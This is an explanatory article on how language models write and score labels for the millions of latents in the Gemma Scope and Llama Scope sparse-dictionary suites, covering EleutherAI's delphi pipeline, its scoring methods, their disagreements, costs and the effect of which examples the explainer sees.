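# Automated labelling of every latent in the Gemma and Llama dictionary suites

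## What the dictionary suites contain and why their latents need labels

Gemma Scope and Llama Scope are free collections of sparse dictionaries, which are small neural networks that split the internal activity of a larger language model into many units called latents. Google DeepMind built Gemma Scope for its Gemma models, and a group at Fudan University built Llama Scope for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Ideally, each latent stands for one thing the model can represent, such as an idiom or a connection to France. The two suites released in 2024 together hold more than 50 million latents, and training does not name them. Other language models therefore write a short description, or label, for each latent, and language models also test the labels. Anyone looking for a particular concept inside one of these models depends on how accurate the labels are.

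### Layers, the residual stream and activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In Llama-3.1-8B the list has 4,096 numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model, and each layer has two parts. The attention sublayer brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The MLP sublayer (short for multilayer perceptron, a plain small neural network) then works on each token's vector by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write out in two steps, here slightly simplified:

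x_mid = x_pre + attention(x_pre and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, with every layer taking its input from the stream and adding its output back. An activation vector is the list of numbers the model produces for one token at one chosen place, such as the residual stream after layer 15 or the output of the MLP in layer 3.

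Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the announcement of the first suite, explains that a typical neuron, one of the MLP's individual units, is active for many unrelated things. Researchers had once hoped that each neuron would match one concept. The usual explanation is that a model represents far more concepts than it has numbers to hold them, each as a direction in the space of activations, and that this works because only a few concepts are present at once. For example, relativity is relevant to a sentence about Einstein but almost certainly not to one about omelettes. Sparse dictionaries are based on this hypothesis, which has some known counterexamples.

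### The sparse autoencoder

Most of the dictionaries are sparse autoencoders. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the technical report on the suite, define one by an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is an activation vector from the language model. The matrix W_enc has one row for each latent. The encoder takes the dot product of x with each row, adds an offset from b_enc, and passes the results through σ, a function that sets everything below a threshold to zero. The output, f(x), is a list of each latent's activation on this token, and nearly all of these activations are zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space and belongs to one latent. To reconstruct x, the decoder scales each column by its latent's activation, sums the scaled columns, and adds a constant vector, b_dec. If the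 dictionary is good, the result, x̂, is close to x.

A dictionary's width is its number of latents, which is much larger than the length of x. Llama Scope encodes a vector of 4,096 numbers using a dictionary of 32,768 or 131,072 latents, about 50 of which are active on an average token.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make one quantity small. For Gemma Scope it is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

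The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second counts the active latents, and λ sets the penalty for each. Without that penalty, a dictionary with more entries than x has dimensions could reconstruct x perfectly using meaningless latents. Llama Scope instead enforces sparsity by keeping only the 50 strongest latents on each token during training, then replaces that rule with a fixed threshold after training. In the released suites, each latent is therefore either on or off for a given token, so it makes sense to ask a labeller when it is on.

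*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an encoder view of a latent, based on the inputs that activate it, from a decoder view, based on its direction. A label can describe either the text that activates a latent or the latent's effect on the model once active, and the two descriptions may not agree.

Many papers call these units "features". Lieberum and colleagues call them "latents" because "feature" also means a concept that the language model itself is thought to use. Whether autoencoders find those concepts at all is one of the open problems they list.

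### Transcoders

A transcoder uses the same two equations with a different target. Its input x is the residual stream on its way into an MLP sublayer, and its output should match what the MLP produces from that input. Dunefsky and colleagues train it to make

‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

small, where the last term adds up the activations instead of counting the active latents. So an autoencoder breaks down a state of the model, while a transcoder imitates one of its computations. Each transcoder latent picks up one direction where the MLP begins and adds another where it ends.

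Transcoders let researchers trace how latents in different layers affect one another. For two transcoder latents on the same token, the earlier latent's direct contribution to the later one is its activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction. The dot product depends only on the weights, not on the text, so a researcher can compute it once for the whole model. Without labels, though, the researcher learns only that one numbered unit feeds another with a certain strength.

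A small blind comparison gives no reason to expect worse labels for transcoder latents than for autoencoder latents. Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 latents from a transcoder with 50 from an autoencoder, both from layer 15 of the small model Pythia-410M, and judged each without knowing its origin. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the autoencoder latents, with 8 doubtful cases in each group. The comparison covers only one layer of one model, and the judges were the method's inventors.

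### The three suites

Each dictionary belongs to one site, which is one place within one layer, and a suite has dictionaries for every layer. The table lists the dictionaries that each suite supplies throughout a model, then the additional ones at selected layers.

| Suite | Models | Sites on every layer | Widths on every layer | Additions at selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and 9B (42 layers) | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream; transcoders on 2B only | 2B: 16,384 and 65,536 (transcoders 16,384 only); 9B: 16,384 and 131,072 | Residual stream up to 1,048,576 latents; three layers each of Gemma 2 27B and of the chat version of 9B |
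| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream, transcoder | 32,768 and 131,072 | None |
| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and chat versions | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream, transcoder | 16,384 and 262,144 | Four layers per model with more widths, the residual stream up to about a million latents; dictionaries that span several layers |

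Llama Scope has two dictionaries at each of 4 sites in each of 32 layers, one with 32,768 latents and one with 131,072. That gives 256 dictionaries and 20,971,520 latents in total.

Google DeepMind counts more than 400 dictionaries in Gemma Scope, with more than 30 million latents, "though many features likely overlap". About half of those latents are in the wide dictionaries of the 9B model (42 layers × 3 sites × 131,072 latents = 16,515,072). The total excludes the additional versions of each dictionary that Lieberum and colleagues released at different sparsity levels, which bring the count to more than 2,000 dictionaries. Someone looking up the latent for a concept at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B must therefore choose a site, a width and a sparsity level.

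Google DeepMind's announcement of 19 December 2025, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), gives the size of the newer suite as over 1 trillion trained parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data, rather than as a number of latents. The list of dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) gives some idea of that number. Each layer of any Gemma 3 model has three autoencoder sites, each with one dictionary of 16,384 latents and one of 262,144, for a total of 835,584 latents. This total covers only one of two sparsity settings and excludes transcoders. McDougall and colleagues also changed the transcoders by training a version that adds a term, W_skip x, to the decoder's output. This term carries the linear part of the MLP's computation, so the latents only need to account for the rest.

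### Why a latent has no name

Training optimises for accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and it does not specify which concepts the latents should represent. Google DeepMind considers this an advantage because it lets researchers discover structure they did not predict. The drawback is that a finished latent is only a row in one matrix, a column in another, and an index number, with no description of its meaning.

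To find out what a latent stands for, somebody has to collect activating examples, which are stretches of text where the latent is active, and look for what they have in common. Google DeepMind shows one latent that fires on "hot" in "hot cakes", on "Croesus" in "rich like Croesus", and on "socks" in "knock their socks off". A reader soon guesses that it fires on idioms, but it may fire only on comparisons and exaggerations, and a handful of examples isn't enough to tell. At one minute per latent, a person would need about 350,000 hours, or some 175 working years, to get through Llama Scope.

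### The first attempt: GPT-2's neurons

Language models were already labelling neurons before the suites existed. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), published by OpenAI in May 2023, applied the method to neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Later work applied almost the same procedure to latents. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the steps. An explainer, the model that writes labels, receives excerpts on which the neuron was strongly active, together with the activation on each token, and writes a short description. A scorer, the model that tests labels, then uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of an evaluation text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. GPT-4 served as both explainer and scorer. Later projects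 kept the two roles but often replaced the correlation with tests that need less computation.

OpenAI's summary of its paper, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports labels for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored badly. OpenAI described most of the well-explained neurons as "not very interesting". Later layers seemed harder to explain, and GPT-4's labels were worse than those people wrote.

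One experiment suggests that the low scores came from the neurons rather than the explainer. Bills and colleagues used an optimiser to search for directions in the model's activations that GPT-4 could describe well. Atkinson and Feucht report that the directions found in layer 10 scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. The comparison is biased towards the directions, since the search selected them for their scores. Still, it suggests that better-chosen units are easier to label, and sparse dictionaries are meant to provide such units.

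Even the highest-scoring neuron labels were often wrong when checked more closely. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the labels of 300 neurons, all of which had scored at least 0.8. The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases their labels covered, and the labels covered 50% of the phrases the neurons fired on. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not on "Thursday" in another. The original scoring missed such errors because it used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five drawn at random. A sample that small may not include any of the cases that would show a label is too broad.

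OpenAI had also acknowledged that its labels described the text a neuron responds to but not the effect of that response. A neuron that fires on full stops might make the next word start with a capital, or it might help the model count sentences, and the label would be the same in either case.

### Neuronpedia

The public accesses the suites mainly through Neuronpedia, an open-source website created by Johnny Lin. It hosts Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and many smaller releases. Each latent's page typically shows the examples that activate it most strongly, the output tokens it promotes most, and how often it fires. Visitors can search more than 50 million latents and other vectors by running their own text through a model or by typing a phrase that the site matches against the labels. The labels are produced separately from the dictionaries and may not be ready when the dictionaries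 are released. When Gemma Scope 2 came out, its dictionaries were complete, but Neuronpedia's demo page, *Gemma Scope 2*, carried a notice that labels were still being generated and should be finished by 26 January 2026.

A search by phrase compares the visitor's words with labels that an explainer wrote, without using the language model itself, so a latent with a wrong or vague label is effectively hidden. How far a researcher can trust the results depends on how many labels are accurate enough to use and whether the bad ones cluster at certain depths or widths. It also depends on whether a search finds all the latents that carry a concept, since the concept may be spread over several latents in every dictionary.

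## How EleutherAI labelled and scored the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built an open-source pipeline for labelling latents in bulk and ran it on several Gemma Scope dictionaries. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and EleutherAI distributes the code as a library called delphi. The pipeline keeps the explainer and the scorer from OpenAI's work on neurons. Its main addition is a set of scores that take less compute, so the scorer can test each label on 200 texts instead of ten. Most of the published tests use the Gemma 2 9B residual-stream dictionaries with 131,072 latents per layer.

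### From activations to a label

To find out where each latent fires, Paulo and colleagues first ran the model over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public collection of web text, in chunks of 256 tokens, and recorded the activations. They threw away the activations on the special token that opens each chunk, because Google DeepMind had not trained the dictionaries on it.

The choice of text limits which latents can get a label. On average, 15% of a dictionary's latents never fired on the sample, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. Few of them are permanently dead, so a latent without a label may just need longer or different text. Only 5% never fired with chunks of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training. On the Pile, a corpus closer to the training data, only 1% never fired, even with chunks of 256 tokens.

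For each latent, the pipeline next selects 40 activating examples from across the range of activation strengths. Each example is 32 tokens long, and the active token can be anywhere in it. This length keeps the prompt short but leaves out earlier context. If a latent responds to a question asked a page earlier, the explainer receives 40 examples with nothing in common. Paulo and colleagues expect poor labels for such latents.

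The explainer is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Its prompt describes it as "a meticulous AI researcher" looking for patterns in text. Double angle brackets surround the active tokens in each example, and a list after the example gives their strengths. The prompt also includes solved cases, one of which has three examples with brackets around "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The three tokens of "over the moon" have strengths of 5, 6 and 9. The explanation supplied for this case is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

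The explainer's instructions are to describe briefly what the examples share, ignore uninformative examples, avoid listing several possible interpretations, and leave the brackets out of its answer. It must put the label on the last line in a fixed format so that software can extract it. These rules produce tidy labels, but they probably make the labels worse for latents with two unrelated meanings. Because the explainer has to give a single description, it will tend either to pick one meaning or to use a phrase vague enough to cover both.

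Paulo and colleagues also asked the explainer to reason step by step. That took much longer and left the median fuzzing score at 0.76, so they dropped it from the main runs. Removing the activation strengths from the prompt lowered the median by only 0.01.

### Simulation

The pipeline's scoring prompts include an example label that can illustrate all the scores: "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". One test text mentions "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski".

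Simulation is the token-by-token test that OpenAI used for neurons. A good simulation of this latent would give high values to "tight" and "end" and zero to the other tokens. The score is the Pearson correlation over all the tokens in the test texts:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here a is the true activation on a token, p is the predicted activation, and ā and p̄ are their averages. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the true activations score about 0.

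Simulation is the most demanding score because the scorer must find the exact tokens on which a latent fires and judge how strongly it fires on each. Paulo and colleagues doubt that judging the strength matters much. A latent is off on nearly every token, so predicting only when it is on, and always guessing its average strength there, would already capture most of the variation. They also object that simulation usually relies on the strongest activating examples and gives little weight to texts where the latent is off. They think a label should work as a classifier that separates activating texts from all others.

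### Detection and fuzzing

Detection applies this idea to whole texts. The scorer, again Llama 3.1 70B, reads the label and five texts in random order, and answers 1 for each text that fits the label and 0 for each that doesn't. With the football label, it should answer 1 for the text about Gronkowski and 0 for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. The main tests use 100 activating texts, ten from each tenth of the latent's activation strengths, and 100 non-activating texts. The detection score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5.

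In fuzzing, each text comes with brackets around some of its tokens, and the scorer judges whether every bracketed token fits the label. Brackets around "tight end" in the Gronkowski text are correct. Another text also concerns football ("offensive line coaches: they are large, demanding men"), but its brackets surround "about" and "men", so the right answer is 0. The scoring page Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* gives the formula as

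score = (TP/P + TN/N) / 2

where TP/P is the share of correctly marked texts that the scorer accepts, and TN/N is the share of wrongly marked texts that it rejects. With 100 texts of each kind, this equals the plain share of correct answers.

A label can score well on detection while being wrong about which token matters, because the scorer never has to identify that token. Fuzzing, by contrast, can give a high score to a label that names the right kind of token but omits the context required for the latent to activate.

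Both scores tend to be lower for a label that is too narrow than for one that is too broad. In a July 2024 blog post on an earlier version of the pipeline, EleutherAI considers a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it fits all 100 activating texts, and random texts seldom contain the word, so its detection score would be close to 1. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. If half the activating texts contain "won't", the scorer gets only 50 of the 100 right, along with nearly all of the random texts, for a score of about 0.75. A researcher who relied on the scores would choose the broad label, which applies to every "stop" in a corpus. Paulo and colleagues suggest drawing the non-activating texts from latents with similar directions, which would show that the label is too broad, but their main scores use random texts.

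Detection can also penalise more detailed labels. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne used delphi on a Gemma 2 2B dictionary and compared its labels with those of human experts. For one latent, delphi's label was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's label also covered "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer has trouble applying a label with several conditions, even if the label is more accurate.

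The difficulty of fuzzing depends on where the wrongly marked texts come from. EleutherAI's 2024 version put brackets around the wrong tokens in texts that activated the latent, and the scorer was very bad at detecting these errors. The version that Neuronpedia describes puts brackets around random tokens in non-activating texts. This test is easier, but the scorer can often pass it by recognizing that the text is on the wrong topic, without checking the marked tokens.

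### Embedding and surprisal

Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query. An embedding model with 400 million parameters turns the label and each test text into vectors, and the pipeline ranks the texts by how closely their vectors align with the label's. The Gronkowski text should rank above the one about months. The score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen activating text ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. Using a model with 7 billion parameters did not improve the scores significantly.

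This test suits labels that describe a topic, but it does badly when a latent fires on a small grammatical word such as "plus", since texts that share the word may have nothing else in common.

Surprisal scoring measures whether the label makes a text easier to predict. The scorer here is the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which continues text and has had no training as an assistant. For each test text, the pipeline computes

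log p(text | label) − log p(text | "Various unrelated sentences")

The football label should make "tight end Rob Gronkowski" much more probable than the stand-in description does, but should barely raise the probability of the text about months. The texts are ranked by this difference in probability, and the score is again an AUROC. In principle, surprisal scoring rewards a label for both the right topic and the right words. Paulo and colleagues think their version still needs work.

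These four scores, like simulation, test how well a label describes the texts that activate a latent. A fifth new score, intervention scoring, tests labels that describe a latent's effect on the model's output.

### Where the scores disagree

Paulo and colleagues computed all five text-based scores for 800 labels from four layers of Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the scores, which measure how similarly two scores rank the labels.

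| | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Fuzzing | | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

In this order, the scores run from the one that depends most on exact tokens to the one that depends most on the text as a whole. Adjacent scores correlate at 0.71 to 0.79, and the correlation falls steadily as scores get further apart in the order. Simulation agrees least with the other scores, with an average correlation of 0.41. Paulo and colleagues say surprisal agrees least, but their own figures give it an average of 0.47. The weak correlation between simulation and detection (0.44) matters most in practice, because a label that helps a scorer find the right texts may be of little use for finding the right tokens.

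Latent 2 in layer 8 shows how this happens. It fires on "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax", and its label describes verbs that link a subject to additional information. When the brackets surround "is", the scorer recognises a linking verb, and the fuzzing score is 0.90. The detection score is 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Linking verbs occur in so many English sentences that the label barely helps the scorer tell the texts apart. The scorer rejected some sentences on which the latent fires and accepted one about a neuroscientist on which it does not.

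The label for latent 281 in the same layer describes web addresses that contain query parameters. It scores 0.97 on fuzzing, because it is clear whether the bracketed tokens belong to a link. It scores 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer must predict which part of the address activates the latent. The label is good enough for finding a latent related to web addresses, but not for tracing how the model processes an address piece by piece.

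A latent can score much higher on simulation than on embedding, or the reverse. Latent 8 in layer 24 fires on "plus", and its label mentions logical operators and conjunctions. It scores 0.73 on simulation because the scorer can find "plus" in a sentence about installation costs, but only 0.43 on embedding because the sentence as a whole has little to do with logical operators. Latent 10 in layer 16 has a label about words for movement and progression. It scores 0.74 on embedding because its activating texts tend to involve movement. Its simulation score is 0.04, and in one of those texts the scorer predicted activity on "waited" when the latent had fired in "to close down".

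Paulo and colleagues recommend using fuzzing and detection together, and fuzzing agreed best with human graders (a correlation of 0.69). However, later evidence suggests that fuzzing scores are less stable than detection scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) paraphrased the labels of latents in two other models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and rescored them. They then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents. The share was 82% in Pythia and 93% in Apertus for detection, but only 24% and 27% for fuzzing. Paraphrasing a label should not affect how its latent scores relative to others, but under fuzzing it often did.

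Detection's share fell to 18% and 7% when van der Ben and colleagues drew a fresh set of activating examples. Their text samples held only 320,000 tokens each, against 10 million in EleutherAI's run, so they had fewer examples to choose from, which may have made the scores less stable. Even so, the difference between a latent with a detection score of 0.74 and one with 0.78 is probably not worth acting on.

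### Typical scores for Gemma 2 9B

In tests on a sample of about 500 latents from the dictionaries with 131,072 latents, the median score was 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection. The middle half of the labels scored between 0.67 and 0.86 on fuzzing and between 0.63 and 0.85 on detection. In a detection test with 200 texts, a score of 0.74 means 148 right answers and a score of 0.63 means 126, while guessing would give about 100.

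The median embedding score was 0.68. The median simulation score was 0.29, but Paulo and colleagues ran simulation on only 100 latents because of the cost. They report that the middle half of the simulation scores fell between 0.28 and 0.32. That range is surprisingly narrow, given that individual latents in the same paper score 0.04 and 0.73, and it may describe the uncertainty of the median instead of the spread of the scores.

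To show what such numbers look like in practice, Paulo and colleagues labelled latents that fired on a random sentence, in which a man reports a conversation with a woman about a resource centre. They chose the latents without looking at labels or scores:

| Layer | What the label describes | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Feminine third-person pronouns and nouns that indicate a female presence | 0.95 | 0.88 |
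| 20 | Actions, services or objects related to online platforms, accounts and transactions | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 0 | Nouns that refer to people, places, ideas or concepts | 0.68 | 0.56 |

A researcher could look up the first label and rely on it. The second, close to the median on both scores, identifies a general area but not which words in it matter. The third covers so many nouns that it would be useless in a search. Paulo and colleagues set no minimum score for a usable label, so their medians do not directly show what share of the labels are usable.

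### What it would cost to cover Llama Scope

Paulo and colleagues estimate that a million labels cost $200. The table below scales this estimate and their scoring prices to Llama Scope's 21 million latents. The scoring prices are for Llama 70B and 100 test texts per latent. The embedding price is for the small embedding model.

| Step | Price per 100,000 latents | All of Llama Scope |
|---|---|---|
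| Writing the labels | $20 | $4,200 |
| Embedding | $50 | $10,500 |
| Detection | $588 | $123,000 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $142,000 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $755,000 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $3.9 million |

The cheaper form of simulation uses the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens in its prompt. Providers of the leading closed models did not give access to these probabilities, so scoring with those models would require the token-by-token form, in which the scorer writes out each prediction. Scoring Llama Scope this way with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $46 million.

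These scoring prices are for 100 texts, while the main tests use 200. With 200 texts, detection and fuzzing together would cost about $530,000, over 120 times as much as the labels. Scoring costs more because the explainer needs only one prompt per latent, while a scorer that reads five texts at a time needs 20 prompts for 100 texts. Every prompt also repeats the instructions and solved examples, which make up 11,900 of the 17,000 input tokens that detection uses per latent, so a provider that charges less for repeated text would cut the bill considerably.

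The stated price of $200 per million latents for labels looks too low. The forty 32-token examples for each latent total 1,280 tokens, before any instructions or activation strengths. The scoring prices work out to about $0.34 per million tokens, and at that rate the examples alone would cost about $440 per million latents. But even at five times the stated price, labelling all of Llama Scope would cost about $21,000, a small fraction of the cost of testing the labels.

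EleutherAI's 2024 blog post gave very different cost estimates. Its main estimate was $1,300 for 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with Llama 3.1. At that rate, a suite the size of Llama Scope would cost about $18,000. With GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, the post estimated $160 per million latents for labelling and $125 for scoring by detection or fuzzing, so scoring seemed slightly cheaper than labelling.

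The paper's price for detection scoring is $5,880 per million latents, 47 times the blog's, mostly because it covers 20 prompts of five texts each per latent, while the blog's covers only one such prompt. The remaining factor of about 2.4 comes from slightly longer prompts and a model that costs roughly twice as much per token. The blog's price was also too low for its own experiments, which tested each latent on 70 texts. That would take 14 prompts per latent and cost about $1,750 per million latents.

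### Released labels and later pipelines

EleutherAI and Neuronpedia released labels for three sets of Gemma 2 9B dictionaries: the residual stream at both widths, and the MLP output at 16,384 latents. The release leaves out the attention output dictionaries and the wide MLP dictionaries. The paper lists dictionaries for all 42 layers in each set. If the labels also cover every layer, they describe up to 6.9 million latents, or 37% of those in Gemma Scope's main dictionaries for this model. The actual number should be lower because some latents never fired on the sample.

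The release also includes labels for the Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries that EleutherAI trained itself, which have about 262,000 latents each. These labels cannot be used with Llama Scope, because a latent's index number identifies it only within its own dictionary.

Delphi has changed since the paper, and EleutherAI keeps the original code in a separate branch. According to delphi's documentation, the default explainer is still Llama 3.1 70B, but the default text now comes from a different corpus. A new option addresses overly broad labels by searching for non-activating texts that resemble the activating ones in meaning and giving some of them to the explainer as counterexamples. In the "stop" example, these might include "the bus stop".

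The newer code also introduced faults. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that 10 of the 50 activating texts used to test each latent were also among the explainer's examples. In fuzzing, delphi always marked the same position in the non-activating texts. A simple rule that checks this position and ignores the label scores 0.978. So far there is no sign that language models exploit such patterns, but Chen had very few cases that would have revealed this. The scores in the 2025 paper come from older code and may not share these faults.

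*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter set-up. The explainer and the scorer draw on separate collections of articles, so no test text can appear among the explainer's examples. Some of the texts that don't activate the latent being tested do activate another latent with a similar direction, as Paulo and colleagues had suggested. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small, which come from different companies, each write labels and score the other's, whereas in EleutherAI's run Llama 3.1 70B scored its own labels.

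EleutherAI reused the original pipeline, with half as many test texts, to compare sparse autoencoders with transcoders. For *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained new dictionaries of 131,072 latents on the MLP layers of Gemma 2 2B. The autoencoders averaged 80.5% on fuzzing, 75.8% on detection and 0.35 on simulation. Transcoders with the additional linear term that Gemma Scope 2 also uses averaged 84.6%, 79.6% and 0.44. These transcoders scored higher than the autoencoders in all the models tested, which is stronger evidence for transcoders than the earlier blind comparison of 100 latents.

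Other changes would lower or raise the cost. Chen tried Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, and estimated that detection would cost $58 per 100,000 latents, a tenth of the paper's price. At that rate, detection for all of Llama Scope would cost about $12,000. Agents, which run their own experiments on a latent before labelling it, cost more. Parkhamchuk and Payne built one that cost $0.39 to $1.70 per latent, which would come to at least $8 million for Llama Scope. Across 27 latents, it averaged 81.6% on three scores, slightly below delphi's 83.8%.

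EleutherAI has also looked for ways to measure how interpretable a dictionary is without labelling its latents. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* argues that a low score could mean either that the latent is hard to interpret or that the explainer described it badly. Its methods test latents without first generating descriptions, which suits comparisons between dictionaries but leaves researchers without labels to search.

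## Which examples the explainer should see

EleutherAI's pipeline shows the explainer 40 activating examples, even for a latent that fired 10,000 times in the text sample. The 40 strongest tend to show a pattern most clearly, but they are only the top 0.4% of that latent's activations, and the rest can look quite different. When Parkhamchuk and Payne studied latents in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary, the strongest examples often looked clean, while the weaker activations, more than 98% of the total, were much noisier.

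### Strongest, random or mixed examples

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing examples on about 500 latents from the wide residual-stream dictionaries of Gemma 2 9B. The explainer labelled latents from their strongest examples, from a random sample of their activating examples, or from equal numbers in each decile (a tenth of a latent's activations, ranked by strength). These are the median scores:

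| Examples shown | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers per decile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

A random label scores 0.51 on all three. Random and decile sampling perform about equally well, and both score higher than the strongest examples on fuzzing and detection. The gain is small compared with the differences between latents. The middle half of the fuzzing scores runs from 0.64 to 0.83 with the strongest examples and from 0.69 to 0.87 with decile sampling.

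The gain also depends on how Paulo and colleagues tested the labels. They drew the activating test texts equally from every decile, so most of these texts activated the latent less strongly than any that the explainer saw when it was given only the strongest examples. They note that the advantage would disappear if the scorer also saw only the strongest texts. Testing across the deciles is still fairer, because it covers what the latent usually does.

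Labels written from the strongest examples lose accuracy on weaker activations, especially in the lowest deciles, and labels written from mixed examples lose less. Labels from the strongest examples tend to be narrow and concrete, so they miss more texts that activate the latent but produce fewer false positives. Their concreteness may also explain their higher embedding score, since a concrete label is easier to match with a text on the same subject.

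Some of the drop in accuracy on weak activations comes from the dictionary, not from the choice of examples. In their later comparison of autoencoders with transcoders, Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer four examples from each decile for both. Accuracy fell on weaker activations in both cases, but more slowly for transcoders. They suggest that a transcoder latent is more likely to represent a single concept at every strength.

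### The "buffer" and "leftover food" latents

Two latents from Paulo and colleagues show that a label can go wrong whether the explainer sees the strongest examples or random ones. Latent 209 in layer 8 fires on words such as "buffer". Given the strongest examples, the explainer wrote a label about "something that separates, shields, or protects one thing from another", in physical, chemical or digital settings. Given random examples, it wrote a longer label that also covers "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". The narrow label scored 0.74 on detection and 0.80 on fuzzing, while the longer one scored 0.93 and 0.95.

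The activating texts printed in the paper also include "buffet", "rebuffs" and the goalkeeper Buffon, so the latent seems to respond mainly to the letters "buff", whatever the word means. Neither label includes this. The narrow label would badly mislead someone looking for the model's concept of protection or separation.

Latent 293 in layer 32 has the opposite problem. Given random examples, the explainer wrote that the tokens often occur near "prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity". That label scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, barely better than a random label. Given the strongest examples, the explainer identified descriptions of food, often leftovers, and of people eating, serving or storing it. This label scored 0.89 on both tests, which used examples from the full range of activation strengths, so most of the weaker activations must also have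 concerned food. The explainer probably missed this in the random sample because many of the marked tokens were small grammatical words in sentences about food, and it described the words instead of the subject.

Paulo and colleagues picked these latents as illustrations and do not count how often each failure occurs. The medians suggest that the strongest examples produce labels that are too narrow more often than mixed examples produce useless ones, but the food latent lost more on detection (0.35) than the buffer latent (0.19).

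One remedy is to write several labels and keep the highest-scoring one. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that a simple script that did this with different labelling strategies beat both delphi and their agent. They also warn that everything they tried drifted towards labels that scored better without describing the latent any better.

Another remedy is to put both kinds of example in one prompt. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives the explainer up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. The strong examples should make a pattern like leftover food visible, and the others should keep the explainer from choosing too narrow a meaning. *DECODE* (2026), a study of labelling failures in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 16,384 latents, spreads 20 examples across the activation range and adds no extra strong ones.

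### Number, length and prompt details

Paulo and colleagues also varied the rest of the prompt on the same set of latents. The first row of the table shows their standard setting, and each of the other rows differs from it in one way.

| Setting | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 examples of 32 tokens, strengths shown | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 10 examples | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
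| 20 examples | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 60 examples | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 16 tokens per example | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 64 tokens per example | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Activation strengths left out | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Differences of 0.01 mean little here, because the standard setting's embedding score is 0.67 in some of the paper's comparisons and 0.68 in others.

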